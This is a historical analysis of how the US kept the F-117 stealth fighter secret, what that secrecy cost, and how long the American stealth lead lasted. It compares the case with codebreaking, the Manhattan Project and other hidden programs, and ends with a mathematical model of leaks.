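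In early 1986 a trade newsletter claimed that American satellites had found a Soviet stealth prototype. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Stealth' Plane Believed Spotted* repeated the claim and attributed it to "some intelligence analysts". The newsletter said the Soviet effort was based on radar-absorbent coatings, which a satellite photograph of an aircraft on the ground would not reveal. An unusual shape could have prompted the suspicion, but shape alone could not show how well the aircraft avoided radar.

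CIA analysts were still cautious in 1988, when they wrote that the Soviets "may be at the prototype stage". They inferred this by comparing what the Soviets had acquired and read with the usual length of a Soviet weapons programme. The summary mentions no sighting of an aircraft. The Soviet Union broke up three years later without bringing a stealth fighter into service.

### The 1985 estimate

The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (1985), a 30-page special national intelligence estimate, was the most ambitious American study of the subject. It gave the joint view of the American intelligence agencies on whether the Soviets could counter American stealth and whether they intended to try.

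The paper examined existing and forthcoming Soviet defences, including early warning radars, fighters, surface-to-air missiles, anti-aircraft guns and the command systems that linked them. It also covered future technical responses, possible Soviet stealth aircraft and ballistic missiles, and gaps in American intelligence. Its main conclusion about air defence, as quoted by Wavell Room, was that Soviet defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft and cruise missiles "for at least the next decade".

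The agencies approved the estimate on 26 June 1985 and agreed to limit its circulation. *Distribution of SNIE on the Soviet Reactions to Stealth* (Nall, 1985) describes the argument over who should receive it. After "much prodding", Julian Nall, the national intelligence officer for science and technology, obtained a list from the Pentagon that asked for 50 copies. He first told the CIA's deputy director that he had no objection to the list, but nine days later he recommended 37 copies.

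| Proposed cut | Copies saved | Nall's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, from 20 copies to 10 | 10 | None given |
| Deputy under secretary for policy | 1 | The under secretary would receive one |
| Atomic energy adviser | 1 | The estimate did not cover atomic energy |
| Director of Army plans | 1 | The estimate did not cover Army stealth |

Nall thought most of the remaining recipients had good reason to see the estimate. His cuts were small, but they show how closely officials controlled even a study of Soviet reactions. A general in charge of Army plans could be left out because the estimate did not cover the Army's own stealth work.

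The CIA's online catalogue dates the estimate 4 July 1985, while Richelson dates it August. The catalogue dates the 1988 memo 1 July, but the memo contains information available up to 1 August. Both catalogue dates are probably wrong or refer to a different stage of production, but the differences do not affect the findings.

### How much the analysts knew about American stealth

One illustration in the 1985 estimate raises doubts about how well informed the estimate was. A page marked Top Secret showed "Design Considerations for Stealth Aircraft" in a drawing credited to Aviation Week. The magazine had based the drawing on speculation about the rumoured stealth fighter, and Richelson notes that the speculation was badly wrong. By then, Lockheed had been delivering the real aircraft to the Air Force for about three years.

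Richelson suggests that the Air Force may have limited what intelligence analysts knew about American stealth and how they could use that knowledge. Another possibility is that some of the analysts knew the F-117's true shape but used a published drawing because many of their readers did not have access to the programme. In either case, secrecy kept an accurate picture of the aircraft out of a Top Secret study of how the Soviets would respond to stealth aircraft.

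The lack of access affected more than illustrations. To calculate whether a Soviet radar could detect an American aircraft, an analyst needs to know the radar's performance and the aircraft's radar cross section. CIA specialists could describe Soviet defences in detail, but the F-117's cross section was among the most closely guarded facts in the American programme. Without it, the specialists could not say at what distance those defences would detect the aircraft.

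The CIA tried to fix this problem in 1984. In February, Nall, the director of its Office of Scientific and Weapons Research, reviewed the agency's work on stealth. In March he reported that the analysis he had proposed would require 25 new clearances. Specialists in air defence and aircraft would study how well stealth aircraft could penetrate Soviet airspace, and other analysts would examine the strategic consequences and Soviet weapons technology. Nall told the CIA's director, William Casey, that analysts needed the clearances to learn about American research.

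Despite the request, a few people at the CIA evidently knew a good deal about stealth. The same office had directly supported American stealth programmes since 1980, and in November 1983 it analysed the Soviet threat to an unnamed Tactical Air Command programme. This may well have been the F-117, because Tactical Air Command ran the F-117 unit, which had become operational the month before. But the agency did not have enough people with this knowledge for the studies it wanted to do.

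Both concerns were reasonable. Giving 25 more people access would have created 25 more chances of a leak, and Perry had seen leaks begin soon after he briefed more members of Congress in 1980. But if too few analysts had access, the Air Force risked misjudging how long its advantage would last. In 1986 Air & Space Forces Magazine described proposals for a "red team" to build and test the most promising countermeasures to the stealth bomber, which would have required team members to know what they were trying to detect.

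In November 1970, the Air Force began testing secretly acquired Soviet radars at Area 51 under a project called Have Glib. According to an account quoted by Richelson, it arranged real Soviet systems and replicas around Slater Lake, a mile from the main base, to resemble a Soviet air defence complex. By 1976, Have Glib was the largest Defense Department project at the site.

The United States had an advantage because its engineers could measure how Soviet radars performed, while Soviet engineers had no F-117 on which to test theirs. They could learn from press reports that the aircraft existed, but they needed details of its shape and materials, or recordings of its radar echo, to find out whether a new radar would work against it.

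### What the allies knew

The United States was cautious about sharing stealth information even with friendly governments. The CIA's 1984 summary of its support for American stealth programmes was marked "Noforn", which barred foreign nationals from seeing it. The 4450th Tactical Group also used its A-7 cover story when it practised deployments to Britain and South Korea, so ordinary military staff in the host countries were not entitled to know the unit's purpose.

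Several Western countries had started their own programmes to reduce aircraft radar cross sections. The CIA regarded this as a sign of progress but also as a risk, because the Soviets would have more places to get the technology. An ally's research did not necessarily depend on American secrets, since the basic theory was public and the US government had acknowledged stealth in 1980.

According to later accounts, the Reagan administration offered Britain the F-117 in 1986, under the code name Moonflower, while the Pentagon was still refusing to acknowledge the aircraft. Britain did not buy it, but if those accounts are correct, some British ministers and officials knew of the F-117 about two years before the American public did.

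## What did the secrecy cost, and did it prolong the American lead?

Britain declined the F-117 in 1986, when officials told Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, that they did not want to buy hardware "while the programme remains strictly black" (secret), according to The War Zone's *Reagan Invited Thatcher To Join The Top Secret F-117 Program*. The lost sale was one of the smaller effects of secrecy, which also kept the aircraft out of at least one raid and made its pilots harder to train. The United States led in stealth aircraft for about thirty years, but most of that period came after the Pentagon stopped keeping the F-117 secret.

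### Held back from Libya

In 1986 President Reagan ordered air strikes on Libya after the bombing of La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque. The Air Force nearly sent the F-117, which had been combat-ready for more than two years. According to Richelson, it was not used because Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that it existed. *Selective Disclosure*, a study by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, gives the same explanation and cites Ben Rich's memoir. Rich was not one of the officials who made the decision, so his account of Weinberger's motive is probably second-hand.

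Weinberger's caution was defensible. The F-117 was built mainly to penetrate Soviet defences, and using it in a raid on Libya would have revealed to Moscow that it was in service. If an F-117 had crashed there, Soviet engineers might have obtained the wreckage. But the Air Force had spent billions of dollars on a weapon for heavily defended targets, and because of his decision it sent other aircraft to attack some of them.

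Secrecy also reduced the F-117's value as a deterrent. George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, said "there's no deterrence in a black program", though that was only partly true of the F-117, because Harold Brown had told the Soviets in 1980 that stealth worked. They had reason to fear stealth aircraft in general, but could not be sure that any were ready for war.

### Night work and isolated training

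F-117 pilots changed their sleep pattern every week when they went from weekends at home to night work at Tonopah. Colonel Anthony Tolin, who commanded the unit in 1990, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots flew only one sortie on Monday nights and finished early because nobody could be sure they had rested. From Tuesday, after sleeping at the base during the day, they could fly later. The dormitories had locked doors and blacked-out windows to protect that sleep.

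The schedule used up part of a short working week. In 1990 pilots in the two operational squadrons flew the F-117 for 15 to 20 hours a month, and some flew another five or six hours in training jets. These totals were slightly below the Tactical Air Command average, even though the unit could by then fly in daylight. Tolin said daylight especially helped on a pilot's first flight, which until late 1988 had always been at night.

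The magazine names spatial disorientation as the main cause of both fatal crashes, in 1986 and 1987, and the cockpit layout as a contributing factor. It does not mention fatigue. A tired pilot is more likely to become disoriented, but that is not enough to show that the weekly change of hours caused either crash.

The unit also had few chances to practise with the rest of the Air Force. As of July 1990, more than six years after becoming operational, it had recently taken part in two Red Flag exercises, in which fighter units rehearse large air battles, and one Blue Flag exercise, in which commanders practise directing an air war. The magazine describes these as steps to bring the F-117 further into operational war plans. If war had broken out in Europe in 1985, many commanders who needed to coordinate attacks with the F-117 would have been learning about it for the first time.

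CSBA gives an older example of the same problem. In the 1860s the French army developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, so secretly that it had little chance to work out how best to use it, and the gun had minimal effect on the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. The F-117's crews at least knew their aircraft well, and by 1991 they had had two years to practise more openly.

### The price of security

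The Air Force's published total for the F-117, $6.56 billion, does not show how much was spent on security. The closest guide is the B-2 bomber. Westwick's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021) estimates that security added perhaps 15% to the B-2's cost, and CSBA, drawing on his earlier book, gives a range of 10% to 15%. The same proportions would put the F-117's security costs at roughly $600 million to $860 million. This estimate is rough because the B-2 was a much larger programme, with more people to investigate and more documents to track.

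Investigating one employee for a high-level clearance could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months. Meanwhile, the company paid the employee but could not let them work on stealth. On the B-2, classification also separated the design offices from the factory floor, even though stealth depended on engineers and machinists solving problems together.

The F-117's remote base at Tonopah was a further cost, which CSBA puts at $200 million. The F-117 used the base for only about ten years. In 1992 the Air Force moved the aircraft to Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, which was easier to reach and did not require the weekly airlift.

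Secrecy probably saved some money too. Westwick notes that Have Blue flew 20 months after Lockheed received the contract and the F-117 flew after 31 months, partly because few auditors and procurement officers were involved. Congress could not easily interfere with the budget because it could not see it. But the same lack of inspection led to Lockheed's lost documents, and most elected representatives could not judge whether the aircraft was worth its price.

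### Panama and the Gulf War

The F-117 first saw combat in December 1989, thirteen months after the Pentagon acknowledged it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *1st Combat for Stealth Fighter*, about six F-117s flew from Tonopah to Panama at the start of the American invasion. Two each dropped a 2,000-pound bomb near a barracks at Rio Hato to stun the soldiers inside rather than kill them.

The attack went badly. Commanders changed the plan at the last minute, and the first pilot put his bomb where the second was supposed to aim. The second pilot thought the original plan was back in force and dropped his bomb 325 yards wide. But officials in Washington heard that both had scored direct hits, and Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, ordered an investigation when he saw photographs of the craters. The raid did not test stealth either, because Panama had no effective radar. Time's *Bombing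 Run on Congress* suggested that the Pentagon's real aim was to influence public opinion in Washington.

The Gulf War was a much more serious test. Between 17 January and 28 February 1991, F-117s flew about 1,300 missions against Iraq, which had a large radar-based air defence system. They dropped more than 2,000 tons of bombs, and Iraqi defences did not shoot down or damage any of them. The Defense Department reported that 80% of the bombs hit their targets.

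GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an evaluation by Congress's auditors, cast doubt on that figure. The auditors found that about a third of the 1,677 hits in the unit's own database had no supporting video or conflicted with other entries, such as a note that the bomb was a dud. One bomb recorded as a hit had landed 540 feet from its aiming point. The hit rate was 80% if all the doubtful cases were counted as hits and about 55% if they were all discarded. The auditors thought the true rate was somewhere in between.

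They then took account of the missions on which pilots dropped nothing. The Air Force had scheduled 2,271 strikes, and pilots released bombs on 1,702 of them, or 75%. Bad weather prevented most of the rest, because cloud blocks the laser beam that guides the bomb. The chance that a scheduled strike would hit its target was therefore:

- low estimate: 0.75 × 0.55 = 41%
- high estimate: 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%

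In its covering letter, GAO calls this range the "bomb hit rate" and compares it with the Pentagon's 80%, but the Pentagon counted only bombs that pilots had dropped. GAO's range on that basis is 55% to 80%. The lower range is more useful to a commander deciding how many aircraft to send, but the higher range is a better measure of the F-117's accuracy.

The absence of losses is also weak evidence that stealth protected the F-117. Iraqi defences destroyed or damaged 1.7 of the attack aircraft that GAO studied for every 1,000 strikes. At that rate, if each F-117 mission counts as one strike, about two aircraft would have been hit in 1,300 missions and fewer than one lost. F-117s also flew only at night and at medium altitude, which was safer for all aircraft. Non-stealthy F-16s and F-111Fs flew at least as many night strikes without a loss.

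Air Force generals had told Congress that stealth achieved surprise every day of the war and that F-117s needed no support except refuelling, but GAO found that other aircraft had sometimes jammed Iraqi radars for the F-117s. Pilots reported that anti-aircraft guns occasionally opened fire before any bomb had exploded. GAO asked for data on how often Iraqi radars had detected the F-117, but the Pentagon refused to provide it, so GAO could not separate the effect of stealth from the effects of darkness, altitude and jamming.

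Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* attacked an earlier summary of the same work for giving the impression that stealth aircraft had done no better than older, cheaper ones. GAO found no link between an aircraft's price and its performance in the war, but it also accepted that the F-117 may well have been the most accurate aircraft there. It reported that after the third day planners judged the F-117 the more effective choice for Baghdad.

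Whatever the exact hit rate, the Iraqis had known about the F-117 for more than two years and could have seen its silhouette in a magazine. Secrecy about its technical details may have contributed to its success in 1991, but the five years in which officials hid its existence did not.

### The loss over Serbia

On the fourth night of NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, Serb forces shot down an F-117 north-west of Belgrade with a barrage of SA-3 missiles. CSBA attributes the loss to a lucky combination of simple tactics, Serb adaptation to American methods, and poor planning by overconfident American forces. According to Airforce Technology, a long-wavelength radar detected the aircraft when its open bomb-bay doors briefly enlarged its echo.

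The wavelength matters because the edge currents that Ufimtsev described are strongest within about one wavelength of an edge. At a wavelength of a metre or two, these currents cover much of the aircraft, and carefully angled panels have less effect. But long-wavelength radars generally locate a target less precisely, so a missile crew may know that an aircraft is nearby without being able to aim at it.

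The Serbs shot down an F-117 in 1999 by using old equipment well and with some luck, more than fifteen years after the aircraft became operational. War on the Rocks notes that progress in radar and signal processing has eroded some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft. But stealth still worked in 1999. The newer B-2 flew in the same war against defenders who had studied the Gulf War, and it returned undamaged, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth*.

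The crash also gave away technical secrets. Serbia put some of the debris in a Belgrade museum and reportedly passed other pieces to Russia, whose scientists are said to have used them to improve air defences. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) reports that Chinese specialists also examined the wreck.

### How long the lead lasted

Russia's first stealth fighter, the Su-57, flew for the first time in January 2010. China's first, the J-20, followed in January 2011, while Robert Gates, the American defense secretary, was visiting China. The length of the American lead depends on the date from which it is counted.

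| Starting point | Years until the Su-57 flew | Years until the J-20 flew |
|---|---|---|
| First Have Blue flight, December 1977 | 32 | 33 |
| Stealth announced, August 1980 | 29 | 30 |
| First F-117 flight, June 1981 | 29 | 30 |
| F-117 acknowledged, November 1988 | 21 | 22 |
| First Gulf War missions, January 1991 | 19 | 20 |

The gap is longer when measured by entry into service. The J-20 entered service in 2017, 34 years after the F-117, and the Su-57 in 2020, 37 years after it. The comparison is imperfect because both newer aircraft are fast fighters that can also attack other aircraft, which the F-117 was not built to do. A rival willing to accept a slow, awkward bomber like the F-117 might have produced one earlier.

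The F-117's five years of hidden service would explain only about a sixth of the gap between the first flights, even if each year had delayed Russia and China by a full year. The CIA thought in 1984 that the Soviet Union needed about a decade to develop a new system. At that pace, a programme begun in response to Brown's announcement could have produced a stealth aircraft by about 1990, and one begun when the Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 could have done so by about 1998. Neither Russia nor China flew a stealth aircraft until more than a decade after the later date.

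### Other explanations for the lead

Much of the difficulty in copying these aircraft was in manufacturing them. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, said that the Soviets could not have copied Lockheed's SR-71 spy plane even with the blueprints, because they could not cut, shape and weld titanium well enough. Westwick describes similar problems with stealth. The panels had to fit with unprecedented precision, and many absorbent coatings changed their properties with temperature, pressure and humidity. Workers learned to handle these problems through practice, and a spy could not easily capture that knowledge in photographs.

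*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) makes this argument about modern weapons in general. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others, so a country copying one needs advanced industry and long experience as well as the drawings. Imperial Germany quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleships before the First World War, but China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite far better access to foreign information than Germany had. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) cites intrusions by Chinese hackers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, and concludes that stolen designs are not enough to reproduce such an aircraft.

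This explanation fits the F-22 better than the F-117, which Lockheed built quickly with many parts from existing aircraft. For the F-117, computing and long investment were probably more important. Lockheed needed computers to predict radar echoes and to keep an unstable aircraft in the air, since its flight controls had to react faster than a pilot could. Both abilities came from research the American government had supported for years. From the 1950s the Air Force paid for work on radar scattering at universities in Michigan and Ohio, and it later built a range in New Mexico to measure very faint echoes. By the early 1970s Lockheed and Northrop had engineers who could turn this knowledge into an aircraft.

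The Soviet Union had Ufimtsev but much less of the rest. According to CSBA, American intelligence agencies expected in 1985 that Soviet defences would stay vulnerable for at least a decade. Their reasons included weak sensors and information processing, a shortage of sophisticated ranges for measuring radar echoes, slow development, and the huge cost of replacing an existing air defence network. Learning that a squadron was flying from Tonopah would not have fixed any of these problems.

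Soviet priorities probably helped prolong the American lead too. The Soviet military spent about 15% of its budget on air defence, as much as on its navy, because protecting its own territory came first. Its planners therefore had more reason to look for ways to detect stealth aircraft than to build them. Soviet theorists understood the importance of stealth, and Westwick argues that in some respects they did so earlier than the Americans. But a programme begun in the mid-1980s would not normally have put an aircraft into service before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and Russia then had much less money to continue one.

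The collapse cannot explain why China took until 2011. China's aircraft industry was less advanced in the 1980s and needed time to develop, which supports the argument about manufacturing.

American officers also attribute their advantage to the way they use the aircraft. According to a US Air Force study reported in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), China overestimates the role of technology and overlooks how the United States combines stealth with other forces. GAO's findings about jamming in the Gulf War support part of this. But doctrine can explain only how well an air force uses stealth aircraft, and China and Russia had none for about thirty years. The Air Force, which produced the study, also has an interest in believing that its methods are hard to copy.

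These causes are difficult to separate, because money paid for the computers, ranges and skilled workers, and secrecy protected some of the results, especially coating recipes and measurements of radar echoes. The wreck from the 1999 crash may have helped Russia and China with materials, but it is unlikely to have made their rival aircraft possible. Both aircraft flew within twelve years of the crash, roughly one development cycle after Russian and Chinese engineers could first handle pieces of an F-117, so one could argue that technical secrecy was important. However, neither copied the F-117's faceted shape, and by then both countries could draw on two more decades of open research and better computers.

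### The best case for secrecy

Secrecy was more likely to delay countermeasures than to delay rival aircraft. A country may need a decade or more to build a stealth fighter, but it can move a radar in days. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) explains that an opponent who learns of a capability may be able to weaken it. CSBA adds that concealment can persuade an opponent that a threat is still theoretical, so that it puts off spending on a defence.

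The F-117 was vulnerable to this kind of response. It was slow, carried little to defend itself, and depended on computer-planned routes around enemy radars. A Soviet commander who knew its radar cross section from each direction could have estimated where the gaps in his coverage were and moved radars to close some of them. Even without those figures, proof that the aircraft was in service would have given him a reason to experiment with older long-wavelength radars and new tactics, as the Serbs did in 1999.

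Press estimates of the B-2's radar cross section varied too widely to help a planner position radars. Westwick found published figures ranging from 5 square metres down to 0.000001. Because detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross section, the highest figure gives a range about 47 times that of the lowest. The radar in the Air Force Academy's example would detect the larger target at about 700 km and the smaller one at 15 km.

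The United States could also check whether its secrets were still safe. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the Americans from 1977 to 1985 and could tell them what new radars the Soviets were developing. Some intelligence historians doubt his information, but if it was sound, American officials could learn of a countermeasure years in advance.

It is uncertain how much secrecy delayed the Soviet response. According to CSBA, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8% a year after the F-117 entered service, to pay for new radars, missiles and interceptors. At that rate a budget doubles in nine years, so Soviet leaders were not waiting for the Pentagon to confirm that the aircraft existed. The 1980 announcement and the expected B-2 had already given them reason to spend. Secrecy about the F-117 may have led them to spend less effectively or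 with less urgency, but showing this would require Soviet planning documents from those years.

Secrecy would have helped most in a war with the Soviet Union between 1983 and 1988, when F-117s might have surprised defenders who had not prepared for them. No such war happened, and the F-117 never dropped a bomb in combat while its existence was secret.

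## Which conditions let a deployed capability stay hidden?

The F-117 stayed unacknowledged for five years because several circumstances favoured secrecy at the same time. The table lists them as conditions that another programme could meet or fail.

| Condition | How the F-117 met it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Few people know, and the law punishes talking | Officials admitted people individually; about 2,500 worked at the base | Someone gains by talking, or does not fear the penalty |
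| One buyer, with no need to advertise | The US Air Force was the only customer | The maker needs more customers, or the government wants to impress a rival |
| A remote site under state control | Tonopah, inside a closed range | Operations move to a place where outsiders live or work |
| Little for outsiders to observe | Closed hangars and night flights | A wreck, a clear photograph or an unexplained bill |
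| A plausible cover story | A unit that really flew A-7s | Outsiders find a fact that the story cannot explain |
| Readiness without use | No combat before December 1989 | The owner uses the capability and witnesses recognise it |
| Rumours wrong enough to mislead | A rounded "F-19" | Outsiders can tell an accurate leak from the false ones |

Several of these conditions failed before 1988, but a failure usually exposed only part of the secret.

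Some conditions took constant work to maintain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the programme favoured mature recruits at first, partly because its leaders expected them to handle the security rules better. Those rules became harder to enforce as the unit grew.

The government also needed legal backing to control a site, as Richelson shows for Area 51. In 1961 Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's secret aircraft projects, wanted to know why the government had not yet removed the people who held property around the base. In the 1990s a threatened environmental lawsuit might have forced officials to disclose what happened there. President Clinton exempted the site from any waste law that would have required disclosure, and President Bush issued a similar order in 2003.

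Whether a government needs to advertise a capability is partly its own choice. Green and Long argue that governments weigh the political benefit of revealing a capability against the military benefit of hiding it, and are more likely to reveal it when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. Whether an aircraft is worth hiding could therefore change from year to year.

### Tacit Blue

Northrop's experimental Tacit Blue tested whether a stealthy aircraft with curved surfaces could watch a battlefield from close to the front line. It met nearly all the conditions and stayed secret much longer than the F-117. It first flew in February 1982 and made 135 flights. The last was on 14 February 1985, according to the aviation reporter Lopez, and the Air Force then put the aircraft into storage. The Air Force declassified it and put it on display in 1996, according to the National Museum of the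 U.S. Air Force's *Northrop Tacit Blue*.

Tacit Blue was a small project, and only five test pilots flew the aircraft. The Las Vegas Sun's *Air Force lifts plane’s secrecy* puts the cost at $136 million to build and about $29 million to test, together roughly a fortieth of what the F-117 cost. The Air Force had no combat unit to train, no fleet to maintain and no reason to fly the aircraft across California at night. Tacit Blue did not fly for 11 of the 14 years between its first flight and its unveiling.

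That makes it a limited guide to hiding a deployed capability. The Air Force and a contractor kept a complete aircraft secret for well over a decade, but the Air Force never had to operate it as a weapon. Bird of Prey, a later McDonnell Douglas demonstrator, had a similar history. It flew 38 times between 1996 and 1999, and the Air Force revealed it in 2002 because its design techniques had become standard practice. In both cases, officials chose when to reveal the aircraft, and they did so after its technology had passed into other aircraft or common use.

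### How the Allies disguised codebreaking

Allied codebreaking in the Second World War is a better test, because commanders used it constantly. Intelligence from the enemy's high-grade codes and ciphers, including those of the German Enigma machine, was called Ultra. Roughly 10,000 people worked for Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, by the end of the war, but the first popular account in Britain appeared only in 1974. One author had found out about the Enigma success while researching a book published ten years earlier, and had agreed to keep it secret.

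The Allies hid how many of the enemy's coded messages they could read, but did not try to hide that they intercepted enemy radio signals, which every army did. *Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources*, a 1943 order from General Eisenhower's Allied Force Headquarters, explained that an enemy who suspected interception in general might do nothing about it. But if he learned that the Allies had known the exact position of one of his units on a particular night, he would realise that they had read a coded message. He would then change that code and probably others like it.

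The order dealt with signals intercepted near the front, and it admitted that some information was still reaching the enemy. Even the phrase "reliable source" had become a giveaway. Officers were to invent another origin for the information, or give an order that made sense without one:

| What the intercept revealed | What the officer could pass on |
|---|---|
| The enemy has postponed an attack by two hours | Reconnaissance shows a large enemy concentration; prepare for an attack within three hours |
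| An enemy unit will leave a hill at dusk | Keep close contact, and attack if the unit shows signs of withdrawing |
| An enemy battalion is waiting for ammunition | Prisoners say that convoys normally use this road between certain hours |
| Two armoured divisions are working together | Air photographs show more tanks than expected, probably nearer 70 than 50 |

USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* (communications intelligence), a declassified study for the board that oversaw American codebreaking after the war, describes the wider system. Before attacking a target found through codebreaking, commanders sent out a reconnaissance patrol or aircraft to give the enemy an ordinary explanation for the attack. Staff could attribute information to real or invented secret agents, or to a less valuable kind of intercept. They also left precise times, places and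 target names out of written orders, in case the enemy captured the orders.

In the Atlantic, the US Navy gave commanders at sea the estimated positions of German submarines and implied that the estimates came from direction finding, which locates a transmitter from the bearing of its signal. According to USCIB, the Germans concluded that the Allies had invented a much better long-range detector. The study's sponsors had an interest in praising their own security, but the German mistake was reasonable, because the Allies did use direction finding and radar, and better equipment could have explained their success.

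Early in the Second World War, British officials presented all their high-grade intercepts as reports from secret agents. Finest Hour (2011), a journal about Churchill, describes a decrypted message that Churchill sent to General Wavell in North Africa under the prefix "OL", for Orange Leonard. Anyone else who saw it would have taken Orange Leonard for a spy.

According to a British liaison officer cited in the American study, some readers believed this disguise and threw the reports away because they assumed that the agents were "untrustworthy scoundrels". Others guessed the true source and sometimes used the information carelessly. The codebreakers had no authority over these readers because they had never officially been told the source.

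The Allies later relied more on controlling who received Ultra. At each headquarters, they named the officers who could see it, usually the commander and a few senior staff. Special liaison officers delivered it and could warn a commander that a planned operation might endanger the source. On American submarines in the Pacific, only one or two officers saw the information, which arrived disguised and often mixed with American slang.

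These restrictions caused problems. French forces under American command in Europe received conclusions without the evidence, and for about six months they protested that the Americans were badly underestimating the enemy. The consequences were more serious before the attack on Pearl Harbor, when American officials were already reading Japan's coded diplomatic messages. A congressional committee later found that the officials had shared this intelligence so narrowly that many people who needed it never saw it.

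Codebreaking shows that a capability can stay secret through regular use if the result of each use has another believable explanation. When a convoy avoids a submarine, the enemy may put it down to luck or good radar. A stealth aircraft is harder to disguise in action, since its bombs hit a defended target when no aircraft was detected approaching. It can also crash and leave wreckage.

### The atomic bomb and the RQ-170

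The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. The American public learned of the bomb only in August 1945, when the United States used it against Japan in an explosion that nobody could have attributed to an ordinary weapon.

The Soviet government knew much earlier. Two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, and a machinist there, David Greenglass, passed technical information to Soviet intelligence. When President Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had also noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He took this as a sign that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, and he warned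 Stalin.

The project had strict compartments and severe penalties, so it met the first condition reasonably well by the usual measures, but it still failed to keep its secret from its most capable rival. The penalties did little to deter people who believed they were helping a good cause. Spying, unlike a leak to the press, produces no news story, so the owner of the secret may go on believing it is safe. Anyone who claims that a capability stayed hidden therefore has to specify from whom. How well the F-117 stayed hidden from the American press is well documented, but what Soviet intelligence knew about it is much less certain.

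The RQ-170, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, stopped being secret after the Air Force took it abroad. Photographs from Kandahar airfield in Afghanistan reached the press in 2009, and the Air Force confirmed the drone's existence that December. Foreign troops, contractors and journalists passed through Kandahar, and the Air Force could not close the surrounding land and airspace as it had in Nevada. The drone had to be near its targets, so the Air Force could not protect the secret by keeping it at home.

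The RQ-170 remained useful after the photographs appeared. According to Richelson, one watched Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan before the American raid of May 2011. People in Pakistan could have read about the drone without knowing that one was overhead. That December, an RQ-170 came down in Iran, which recovered it and displayed it on television. This did more damage to secrecy than the photographs because Iranian engineers could examine the aircraft itself.

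### Which conditions survive

A deployed capability can stay hidden only if nobody can recognise it from its effects. Codebreaking shows that this is possible even when the capability is used. Keeping it ready but unused is the simplest way to meet the condition, and for a bomber it may be the only reliable one.

A remote site is not always necessary either. Bletchley Park was beside a railway junction about 50 miles from London, but its work consisted of papers and machines inside buildings, so a passer-by could learn little from it. Aircraft need remote land because they have to come outdoors. Remoteness is therefore one way to limit what outsiders can see. Limited visibility is the more general condition, and it fits these cases well. It helped Tacit Blue and Bletchley Park stay secret, and the F-117 and the RQ-170 both lost some of their secrecy when people saw something their owners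 had meant to hide.

Cover stories matter when outsiders can see part of the activity. Tacit Blue hardly needed one while it sat in storage, but the codebreakers needed a new one almost every day. The best stories relied on something real, such as the A-7s at Nellis or the Navy's direction-finding stations.

The size of the workforce matters less than how many people could describe the secret and whether any of them want to. Tens of thousands of people in the Manhattan Project could not have explained the bomb to a spy, but Fuchs could. Legal penalties help against careless talk and against people who want money or attention, but are much weaker against someone acting from conviction.

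Misleading rumours helped keep the F-117 secret and probably protected Allied codebreaking, but they are hard to plan because they depend on what outsiders already believe. They also usually last only while the technical details stay secret. They are better treated as a benefit of other precautions than as a separate requirement.

The condition about buyers is the least tested, because every capability here belonged to a government, which could pay for it without finding customers. These cases are consistent with the condition, but none shows what happens when a company has to sell the capability it wants to hide.

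### Putting a number on leaks

The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. His model assumes that each person has the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in a year, and that one leak is enough. For N people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

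φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

He then treats φ as the average number of leaks per year. The chance of exposure within t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed: the National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each scandal had reached at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. The NSA case gave the lowest rate, 0.00000409, or about four leaks per million people per year.

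For 2,500 people over the F-117's five years, the calculation is:

- φ = 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^2,500 = 0.0102
- L = 1 − e^(−5 × 0.0102) = 0.050, or 5%

Grimes gives 2,521 as the largest number of people who could keep a secret for five years with no more than a 5% risk of exposure. The F-117 workforce was almost exactly that size, but the result depends heavily on the inputs.

| Assumption | Chance of exposure in five years |
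|---|---|
| 2,500 people, lowest leak rate | 5% |
| 10,000 people, lowest leak rate | 18% |
| 2,500 people, leak rate from the FBI case | 90% |
| 2,500 people, leak rate if only 300 people knew of the NSA programme | 96% |

The 10,000 in the second row is only an illustration, but 2,500 is certainly too low a count of everyone who knew, because it covers the base at Tonopah and leaves out Lockheed's factory, the Pentagon and Congress. The last row reflects an objection in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017). Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff, although perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about the programme. If the true number was 300, each of them was about a hundred times as likely to talk as Grimes's lowest rate implies. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) reuses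 that rate, so its results depend on the same count.

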